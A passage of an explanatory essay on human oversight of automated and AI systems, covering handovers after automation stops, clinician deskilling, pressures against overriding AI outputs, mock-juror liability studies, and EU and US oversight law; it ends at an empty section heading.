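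The rules also mean that, unlike real clinicians, the simulated ones never become less worried because of the AI, so hiding a falsely reassuring prediction changes nothing. In a real emergency department, false reassurance could be one of the most dangerous errors. The simulated clinicians also accept every warning about elderly and other high-risk patients, so for those warnings the simulation is effectively in decision mode.

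Real clinicians would also have to interpret missing predictions. If a screen usually shows a warning for sick patients, a doctor may take a blank screen as good news when the auditor has hidden a warning it classified as unreliable. The screen should therefore show that no reliable prediction is available. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to study how hidden predictions affect clinicians' trust and decisions.

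Auditors may also miss the kinds of error that appear only after the hospital starts using the system, because they learned to recognise errors from the main model's predictions on its own training data. A model usually makes fewer and different mistakes on that data than it does with new patients.

### Moving from suggesting to deciding in Utah

An AI can also start in suggestion mode and gain more freedom over time. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the stages. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. Then, until the 500th patient, physicians review the AI's decisions after it has made them. After that, they check only a weekly sample.

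The most important change comes after patient 100. Until then, patients get the treatment only if a physician approves it. After that, they get it unless someone steps in, and the physician's review can only correct a mistake that has already happened. Acne is a sensible condition to start with because the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and most mistakes should be easier to reverse than a wrong dose of a heart drug.

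A hundred patients are too few to find rare errors reliably. If one prescription in 200 were harmful, there would be a 61% chance that there would be none among the first 100 patients. By the 500th patient, that chance would fall to 8%. The later review period therefore matters more than the approval period for finding such errors, provided that the physicians recognise them.

The weekly samples would reveal a new problem more slowly. Suppose the service grew to 200 prescriptions a week, one of them harmful each week, and a physician checked 20. The sample would include a harmful prescription about once every ten weeks. That may be acceptable for a mild rash, but not for a treatment that could seriously injure someone. A pilot like this also needs a rule for returning to full approval, for example after a software update, because results from the first 500 patients are weaker evidence about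 a model that has since changed.

### How programmers loosen control of coding agents

Coding agents go through a similar change, except that users decide when to loosen control. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, can ask before it edits a file or runs a command, or it can act without asking. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approved 93% of the agent's requests.

That figure doesn't show whether users read the requests, or what they did with the ones they should have rejected.

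Many users eventually stop approving each step. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

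More interruptions don't necessarily mean closer supervision. A user who approves each command can stop a bad one by refusing it, but a user who has turned off approval requests has to interrupt. Experienced users may also give the agent longer and harder tasks, where more can go wrong. The figures show that people move from approving steps to stopping the agent when they dislike what it is doing, but don't measure whether they stop it in time.

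How safe it is to let an agent act without approval depends mostly on whether the programmer can undo its actions before anyone reacts to them. It makes sense to let the agent edit files freely but require approval before it deletes data or publishes anything. The programmer is also more likely to read approval requests if there are only a few.

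## What happens after the AI is switched off

When someone switches an AI off, a person usually has to take over its work. That person has to learn that control has passed to them, find out what is going on, and then do the task without help.

On a hospital ward, any of these steps can fail. If the clinical lead switches off the ward's model overnight, a doctor who sees an empty list on the screen in the morning may conclude that no patient is at high risk. A doctor who knows the model is off still has to find out which patients it had flagged, then screen the whole ward with a paper score they may not have used for a year.

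### The seconds a driver needs

Researchers have timed takeovers most thoroughly in driving. In a typical experiment, a person sits in a simulated self-driving car, often reading or playing a game, until they get a signal to take control. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 such studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019) and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond. They were slower if they were holding a phone or tablet, and faster if the situation was urgent. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that people took between about 2 and 26 seconds when nothing urgent was happening.

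Drivers taking over from an automated car can't steer steadily as soon as they touch the wheel. In a 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues, they needed 35 to 40 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a car covers about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than a kilometre in 35. A designer who allows only for the average response time is therefore relying on people who can't yet drive properly, and assuming that nobody is slower than average. Real drivers may well take longer after an uneventful hour, because drivers in a simulator expect something to happen.

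### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed on an Air France Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The flight control system responded as designed. It rejected the unreliable readings, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and changed to a mode with fewer protections, as Flight Safety Foundation explains.

The pilot at the controls moved the stick almost from one end of its range to the other and raised the nose to 11 degrees within 10 seconds. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, investigators attributed these excessive movements to startle and emotional shock when the autopilot disconnected. The plane climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to keep it flying.

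According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot had trained to fly the plane by hand at high altitude, and neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The plane was outside its safe limits less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, before the captain had returned from his rest break. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds. All 228 people on board died. The chief investigator, quoted in DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012), said the copilots never understood that they were in a stall.

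The crew may also have suffered from *mode confusion*, in which people act as if a system were in a different mode from the one it is in. In the A330's normal mode, the computers stop the pilot from stalling the plane. Code7700, a website for pilots, points out that crews spend all their flying time in that mode, so they could easily keep believing the plane couldn't stall after that protection was gone. This explanation is plausible, but it can't be confirmed with the crew.

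One crash can't show how often such handovers fail, and other crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise kept control. But the accident, in which the plane took more than four minutes to reach the sea, shows that a correct automatic downgrade can end in disaster even when people have some time to recover.

### When an insulin pump returns to manual mode

The most studied handovers in medicine happen in people's homes. A *hybrid closed-loop* pump for type 1 diabetes uses readings from a glucose sensor to adjust the background flow of insulin automatically, but the user still enters the carbohydrates in each meal. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which US regulators approved in 2016, was the first to go on sale. According to *Current Diabetes Technology*, it adjusts the flow every five minutes, and users have to calibrate its sensor with a finger-prick test every 12 hours.

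The 670G aims for a glucose level of 6.7 millimoles per litre, using what engineers call proportional-integral-derivative control with insulin feedback (*Benefits and Challenges of Current Closed-Loop Technologies in Children and Young People* compares it with other pumps' methods). In simplified form, the flow of insulin is

*K*₁·(*G* − 6.7) + *K*₂·*S* + *K*₃·*R* − *F*

Here *G* is the current glucose level, *S* is the sum of its recent distances from the target, and *R* is how fast it is rising. *F* is a deduction for insulin still working in the body, and the three *K*s set how much *G*, *S* and *R* each count. Two people with a reading of 9 will get different amounts of insulin if one's glucose is rising and the other's is falling. This is a control formula, not a modern learning system, although the pump also adapts to how much insulin the user has needed over the past two to six days.

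The formula needs a good sensor reading. If the user misses a calibration or the sensor expires, the pump delivers insulin at a fixed "safe" rate for a limited time and then returns to manual mode. The 670G also left automatic mode if glucose stayed very high, or if it had been delivering its maximum or minimum flow for too long. Users therefore often got control back when their glucose was already hard to manage or nobody knew exactly what it was.

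An insulin pump's manual mode is a reasonable fallback for someone who is asleep, because it keeps delivering insulin at preset rates and can still stop the flow when it predicts dangerously low glucose. But those rates may be months out of date, and the pump does not increase the dose if glucose rises.

Many people got tired of the system handing control back to them. In *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, which followed people starting the 670G insulin pump, 36 of 79 (46%) had stopped using automatic mode within a year, most of them because of sensor problems. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* followed 71 children, ten of whom gave the system up. Time spent in automatic mode fell from 78% at four weeks to 63% at six months. Each switch out of automatic mode may have been a sensible precaution,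 but repeated switches led some users to abandon a system that was helping to control their glucose.

Medtronic designed its next pump, the 780G, to leave automatic mode less often. The pump also gives extra doses by itself when glucose is high. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Carlson, Sherr and colleagues, 2022) reports that 157 adolescents and adults spent 95% of their time in automatic mode over about 90 days. In the 670G's main trials, the median had been between 76% and 88%, depending on age. Users of the newer system had 1.2 exits a week, a quarter of them overnight. The most common reasons were that the user had turned automatic mode off or had missed a calibration.

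Being out of automatic mode 5% of the time comes to about eight and a half hours a week, or roughly seven hours per exit.

The newer system also did better in a fairer comparison, a randomised trial called FLAIR in which 113 adolescents and young adults used each system for 12 weeks. Their glucose was in the target range 67% of the time with the newer system and 63% with the 670G, and the newer system produced fewer alerts (*New closed-loop insulin systems*). In everyday use in Egypt, the system left automatic mode about once a week, and users started slightly more than half of these exits (*MiniMed 780G™ advanced hybrid closed-loop system performance in Egyptian patients*).

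Nobody in the trial by Carlson and colleagues had severe low blood sugar or a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood while using the full automatic system. But the trial had no control group, and several of its authors work for Medtronic. It also excluded people who had recently had a severe low and required every participant to have a caregiver in the same building at night, so its results are weaker evidence about someone who lives alone and sleeps through the alarm.

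Users of the newer pump also have more to take over when the automation stops. *Glycemic Outcomes During Early Use of the MiniMed™ 780G* covers more than 26,000 everyday users over the age of 15, and the system automatically delivered 59% of their daily insulin. The preset flow replaces part of that, but users have to work out the correction doses themselves, with less practice than 670G users had.

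### Bainbridge's argument and the colonoscopy study

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, but still expect a person to take over when the automation fails. By then the person has had little practice, and the conditions are probably unusual, so the task needs more skill than normal.

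Bainbridge also thought people needed time to understand the current situation. Operators in industrial control rooms came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, which someone responding to a sudden alarm can't do. Her argument implies that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice. She warned that the first people to supervise an automated system rely on skills they learned by doing the job by hand, which their successors won't have.

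*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors become worse at performing colonoscopies without AI after they have worked with it. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and then used it for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

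Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648. That is 60 fewer patients per 1,000, with a margin of error from 16 to 105, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers told GI & Hepatology News that detection fell at several centres and for most of the doctors.

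The study doesn't prove that the AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. The number of examinations also rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may simply have been busier. The adjusted analysis accounted for patients' age and sex, but the later patients may have been healthier in other ways.

With the AI's help in the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also less than they had found without it in the first. If the AI works, this suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. It could also mean that the doctors were searching less carefully even while the AI was on.

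Three months is a short time in which to lose a skill built over 2,000 procedures. A change of habit seems more likely to me than forgetting, since a doctor used to the AI marking growths may scan the screen less actively.

If clinicians who rely on AI lose habits rather than skills, the loss would be easier to reverse, but a patient examined on the day the AI fails would face the same risk either way.

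A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, then compare how the two groups perform when neither has it. Hospital leaders discussed the danger often in 2026 but did little new work to measure it.

### Keeping the skills alive

Some doctors think medicine can do without certain skills. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He says that 15 or 20 years later, surgeons can handle many of those complications without open surgery.

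Chehade's example is a good reply to Bainbridge if technology also handles the emergencies, but it doesn't help a hospital whose AI is unavailable or has started to fail. Eric Poon of Duke Health said at the same meeting, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable", and asked which skills doctors need to retain.

Some hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement, according to *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026). Banner Health, a US hospital system, examines every AI tool before trainees can use it, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). Experts quoted by The Decoder recommend monitoring doctors' performance and having them practise regularly without AI. It isn't yet clear which of these measures work.

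When doctors practise without AI, their patients don't get its help. In the Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in about 3 more patients per 100 with the AI than without it during the second period. If a centre did one colonoscopy in ten without AI, it would miss adenomas in about 3 more patients per 1,000. That loss might be justified if the practice prevented a much larger fall in detection whenever the AI was off, and centres could also use the AI-free examinations to check whether doctors were getting worse. Simulators are better for practising rarer and more dangerous tasks.

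### Michigan turns off its sepsis alerts

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off the alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model. Nurses had noticed the problem first, reporting more alerts than they could cope with. The hospital's committee on clinical AI made the decision three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient arrived. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the model had learned to associate fever with bacterial sepsis, but during the pandemic many patients had a fever because of a virus.

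In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether the nurses' impression was right. The model was flagging 9% of patients a day three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case and 21% three weeks after it. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

That confirms the extra work but not that the extra alerts were wrong. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy. The remaining patients were also sicker, because the hospitals had cancelled routine operations. The committee may have turned off some correct warnings when patients were in unusual danger.

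Karandeep Singh, who chaired the committee and co-wrote both papers, doesn't report in either what replaced the alerts or whether treatment became slower. Presumably nurses and doctors went back to recognising sepsis from their own observations.

The hospital probably didn't lose much by turning the model off. In a later test at Michigan, the model scored 63% on a measure of how well it separated patients with sepsis from the rest, where guessing scores 50% (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The handover was also easier than an insulin pump's, because the model only made suggestions and clinicians already decided on treatment. A hospital that turned off a much better model after ten years might find that nobody was still looking for the patients it used to flag.

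Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that IT leaders at Parkview Health and elsewhere now design an AI tool's off switch before the tool launches. Hospitals also need a plan for the hours after someone uses it. HFMA recommends plans for working without AI, comparing them to the backup generators that every US hospital keeps for power cuts. Hospitals test their generators by running them, and they could test these plans by switching the model off on a quiet morning.

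### Überlingen and the rule that put the machine first

Relying on a person is sometimes more dangerous than relying on the machine. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

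FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reconstructs the last minute before the two planes collided. The air traffic controller, who hadn't noticed the danger in time, told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the automatic collision-avoidance system on both planes, instructed them to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The DHL crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended. They collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

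The controller was in a poor position to overrule anything. He was working alone and moving between two screens to handle a late arrival at another airport. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision warning on his display. It had also disabled the main telephone line, so a German controller who saw the danger couldn't reach him. He told the Russian crew that the other plane was to their right when it was coming from their left.

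If both crews had followed their TCAS instructions within five seconds, at the usual 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft would have passed roughly 1,500 feet apart. The instructions work only as a pair, so a pilot who follows someone else's advice instead also makes the other crew's manoeuvre dangerous.

The Russian crew acted within the rules they had learned. Their flight manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid. US rules already put TCAS first, but those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) didn't settle which took priority, according to Albright. He also describes a near miss in very similar circumstances over Japan in January 2001, between two planes carrying 677 people.

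After Überlingen, ICAO changed its procedures to require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's. TCAS still doesn't fly the plane, so formally it only makes suggestions, but pilots no longer have a general right to reject them.

The rule suits decisions that must be made within seconds, when the machine has better information than the controller and two crews have to act together. Few decisions on a hospital ward are like that. Even in the air, pilots may depart from the instruction if following it would endanger their aircraft, an exception much like Meehl's broken leg.

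## Whether people have the authority, time and legal cover to override

After the Überlingen mid-air collision, ICAO changed a written rule to limit pilots' right to reject a TCAS instruction. Employers can be less open about limiting their staff's right to override an AI. The override still works, but staff who use it may need a doctor's approval, miss a performance target or have to defend themselves in court.

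### A nurse who needed a doctor's approval

Bannon (2023) describes one such case in the *Wall Street Journal* article *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You*. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received an alert that a patient had sepsis. Beebe was sure it was wrong, because the patient had leukaemia, which can raise the white blood cell count much as an infection does. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after an alert unless a doctor approved an exception. Beebe said she faced discipline if she departed from the protocol and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood as the protocol required, and the patient didn't have sepsis.

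The account of the rules comes mainly from Beebe, who also represented the nurses' union at the hospital. Requiring approval isn't unreasonable in itself, since a needless blood test does far less harm than a missed case of sepsis. Allegheny County also makes hotline workers get a supervisor's approval for some overrides.

The threat of discipline is harder to defend. A nurse who follows a wrong alert has obeyed the protocol, so nobody punishes her for the needless test. If nurses can get into trouble only for rejecting alerts, it is safest for them to follow every alert, even the ones they think are wrong.

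Bannon also cites a survey of 1,042 nurses by National Nurses United, a union. About a quarter said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of those nurses, 17% said they were allowed to override it, 31% said they weren't, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. Nurses with complaints may be more likely to answer a survey by a union that campaigns on the issue, so these figures are weak evidence of how common the problem is, though they do show that Beebe's situation wasn't unique.

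### Targets that tie staff to a prediction

naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth Group, manages care after a hospital stay for private Medicare plans, which cover older Americans. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with past patients and predicts how long they will need in a nursing home. Case managers then follow the patient's progress.

In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news site STAT reported that naviHealth had told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. They based this on internal documents and interviews with former employees, who said that workers could be disciplined or fired for straying from the target. For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. If managers had to meet the target on average across all their patients, they could let one patient stay a week longer only by sending others home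 early.

UnitedHealth says it doesn't use the tool to decide coverage, and that the prediction is a guide for families and care providers. Patients' families have sued, alleging that the company used the tool in place of doctors' judgement and that the tool had a 90% error rate. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of their claims but let the breach of contract claims go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

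The 90% figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. People presumably appeal when they have a strong case, so it isn't really an error rate. A US Senate subcommittee provided firmer evidence in October 2024, when it reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. But the increase alone can't show that the algorithm caused it, or that case managers would have decided differently without a target.

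### Reviews that last a second

A person can have full authority to reject an output but no time to read it. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PxDx at the insurer Cigna. PxDx compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for it, and sends mismatches to a company doctor to sign off as denials. According to internal records, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

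At that speed, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 claims. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, which is nearly 80 doctors working full time for the two months. Nobody could have expected the few doctors involved to review the claims individually.

Cigna disputes the description. It says PxDx is simple sorting technology and not AI, that it speeds up payment for common and fairly cheap procedures, and that patients have already received the care by the time of the review. The last point limits the medical harm, though a patient may still get a bill. Whether the software counts as AI makes little difference here, because a doctor who signs a denial in 1.2 seconds can't be checking it.

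Even people who want to check an AI's work can run out of time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to get wrong, but they had to know its weaknesses to do so. An employer who can't give staff more time could at least tell them which answers to check.

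### How jurors treat a doctor who disagreed with the AI

Toro-Tobon's endocrinologist worried about liability for overriding a cancer flag. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that doctors have reason to worry.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the main study in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked members of the public to read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing something on a scan. In one case, read by 652 people, the radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. In the other, read by 682, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers varied only what people read about the AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for each version.

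| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the plaintiff: brain bleed | Sided with the plaintiff: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist missed the bleed in every row. When the AI had found it, the share of people who sided against the radiologist was 17 percentage points higher than when there was no AI. When the AI had missed it too, the share was 50.0%, compared with 56.3% when there was no AI. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't clearly show that the AI's miss protected the radiologist.

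Telling people how often the AI raises false alarms removed the whole penalty in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case, it made a difference of less than 6 points, which could be due to chance because each group had only about 136 people. According to AuntMinnie, the researchers suggested that people may have judged the two conditions and their outcomes differently. A doctor's lawyer would want to present the false-alarm figure, but it may not always help.

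The figure for wrong all-clears can be misleading. It helped the radiologist in the brain bleed case, perhaps because people reasoned that if such an accurate AI missed the bleed, it must have been hard to see. But if only one scan in 100 shows a bleed, a program that called every scan clear would also be wrong in 1% of its all-clears.

Participants judged only the duty of care, so these percentages aren't the chance of losing a real lawsuit, in which a plaintiff also has to prove that the mistake caused the harm. Participants also read a short description on their own, without hearing expert witnesses or debating with other jurors. Most malpractice cases settle before trial, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, though lawyers who expect jurors to react this way will presumably settle for more.

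A court also never sees the overrides that went well. Suppose a radiologist rejects 100 AI flags and is right about 98 of them. The 98 patients avoid an unnecessary scan and have no reason to sue. Jurors hear only about the other two, and they already know the outcome when they judge the radiologist's decision.

This gives doctors a reason to order tests their patients don't need. For example, if missing a bleed did 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary scan, rejecting a flag would be better for the patient whenever the chance of a bleed was below 2%. But the radiologist suffers none of the harm of an extra scan and could be sued over a missed bleed, so ordering the scan would be safer for the radiologist even if the chance were one in a thousand. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that Bernstein shares this concern about "defensive medicine".

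An earlier experiment had more mixed results. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the physician less liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice in favour of standard care did not similarly reduce judged liability, although legal scholars had expected physicians to be safest if they ignored unusual advice from an AI.

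### Reading the scan twice

A hospital can reduce the penalty for disagreeing with an AI by changing when the radiologist sees its result. In a follow-up published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the same research group gave 282 people the brain bleed case. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who read it once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who read it twice.

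Both radiologists reached the same wrong conclusion, so the second reading helped the doctor but not the patient. In the heart-sound experiment, people who answered before seeing the AI's answer didn't catch more of its errors. A hospital might therefore adopt double reading for legal reasons and assume, without evidence, that it also makes patients safer. Double reading also takes more of the radiologist's time. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI has also missed the abnormality.

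### Who else could be liable

Jurors blame the doctor first. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than the AI's vendor, the health system that bought it or the regulator. The researchers thought this was because people believe the physician controls how the technology is used.

Vendors can cite a doctor's right to override as a defence against liability. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts follow this reasoning, a vendor could protect itself with a contract clause even if doctors have no practical way to check the output. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California,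 Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are now concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do, so the Alabama defence may not work everywhere.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants to move more of the liability to vendors and hospitals. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the AMA's October framework targets indemnification clauses, the contract terms that make a customer cover a vendor's legal costs. In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. It also wants hospitals and insurers to be responsible for harmful errors by products they require doctors to use. It wants AI companies to carry enough insurance and disclose how well their products perform.

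Disclosure could help doctors who override, given how much the false-alarm rate mattered to jurors in the brain bleed case. The proposed legal protection might not help them, because a radiologist who rejects a correct flag can't easily argue that the AI injured the patient. If the law protected doctors who followed bad advice but not those who rejected good advice, agreeing with the AI would become even safer for doctors. A law meant to preserve doctors' judgement would also have to cover reasonable overrides, including some that turn out to be wrong.

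### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit legal requirement for override. Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and stop it in a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

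If nurses at the hospital with the review list could reject a flag only by risking their jobs, the hospital would therefore have trouble arguing that they had the authority Article 26 requires, even with a working button. Article 26 doesn't mention time, though a regulator could reasonably treat it as part of the necessary support. Neither article requires evidence that people's decisions are better than the ones they replace.

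These duties don't apply yet because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them, as Bauer (2026) explains in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists directly, such as hiring, credit and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, which include many medical devices.

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that the requirement will be hard to enforce even then. Article 14 concerns what people are able to do, but a regulator mostly sees paperwork showing that a company assigned and trained someone. Like Bainbridge, Bauer expects people to become less able to step in when a system works well. Bauer proposes that providers promise to pay if their human backup fails, since a provider without a real backup couldn't afford the promise. The idea is ingenious, but it rests on a mathematical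 model, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted the legal argument it needs.

European law addresses purely formal oversight. According to Bauer, the European Commission's draft guidelines say that adding a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't in practice overturn its output. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly under data protection law in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender formally makes the choice.

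### What US law requires

US law treats the clinician's ability to check a recommendation mainly as a reason to regulate the software less. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as patient records or published guidelines, and it must give its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

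The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Software can help meet the last condition by showing in plain language which patient data it used, how it reached the recommendation and what its limits are. The FDA considers independent review unlikely in urgent decisions because the clinician may not have time. So a program that suggests a blood pressure drug at a routine visit may not be regulated, but one that recommends what an emergency team should do in the next few minutes probably will be. The radiology tools in the jury experiments are devices because they analyse images.

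The FDA's point about urgent decisions is sensible, but doctors can be short of time at routine visits too. The exemption depends on whether clinicians could review the recommendation, and no one has to show that they do. A vendor can therefore avoid FDA review by relying on a check that may seldom happen. Bettelheim reports that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, but such a framework wouldn't cover software that doesn't count as a device.

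State laws more often require a person to make a decision than protect that person for making it. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified professional to make an insurer's decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. The law would stop fully automatic denials, but an insurer could still give its doctors too many cases to read. Texas has allowed practitioners to use AI for diagnosis since September 2025 if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it, but the law doesn't guarantee them protection if they reject the AI's advice.

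Nurses like Beebe may have some protection under older laws. California bars hospitals from retaliating against staff who complain about the quality of care, which could cover a nurse who reports a faulty alert. A nurse who declines to follow the protocol without reporting a problem would probably have a weaker claim.

### Green and Elish on what oversight rules do

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that these policies can be worse than useless. Green examined 41 of them. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them depend on people being able to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, and Green thinks the evidence shows that they can't.

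A rule that allows people to override an AI makes a flawed system easier to approve, even if they lack the authority, time or legal cover to do it. An agency that wants to use a questionable risk score can answer every objection by saying that an official makes the final decision. The agency then never has to show that the score is good enough to use, and the vendor has less reason to improve it.

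Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. It could not give that evidence if it planned to have doctors sign each denial in a second. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case.

This is a strong argument against substituting override for testing, but a weaker one against allowing override. The Allegheny hotline workers compensated for many scores that a technical fault had made too low, and no review before launch could have found a fault that appeared later. Green's remedy also depends on a thorough assessment before launch, which P12 doubted anyone could complete. An agency needs to test the algorithm before launch and still let people stop it afterwards.

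*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) argues that after an accident, the blame falls on the nearest person, who may have had little control. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because taking the blame protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's examples is Air France 447, where public attention focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the system that had left them unpractised and then handed them control of the aircraft.

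In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator had been looking at a phone. US accident investigators named the operator's inattention as the immediate cause, but also criticised Uber for failing to guard against the predictable complacency of someone watching a car drive itself. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

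The operator deserved blame because they had a working brake and a duty to watch the road, but the people who designed the job escaped most of it. Gaube and colleagues note more generally that poorly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so.

### Reasons for override that don't depend on accuracy

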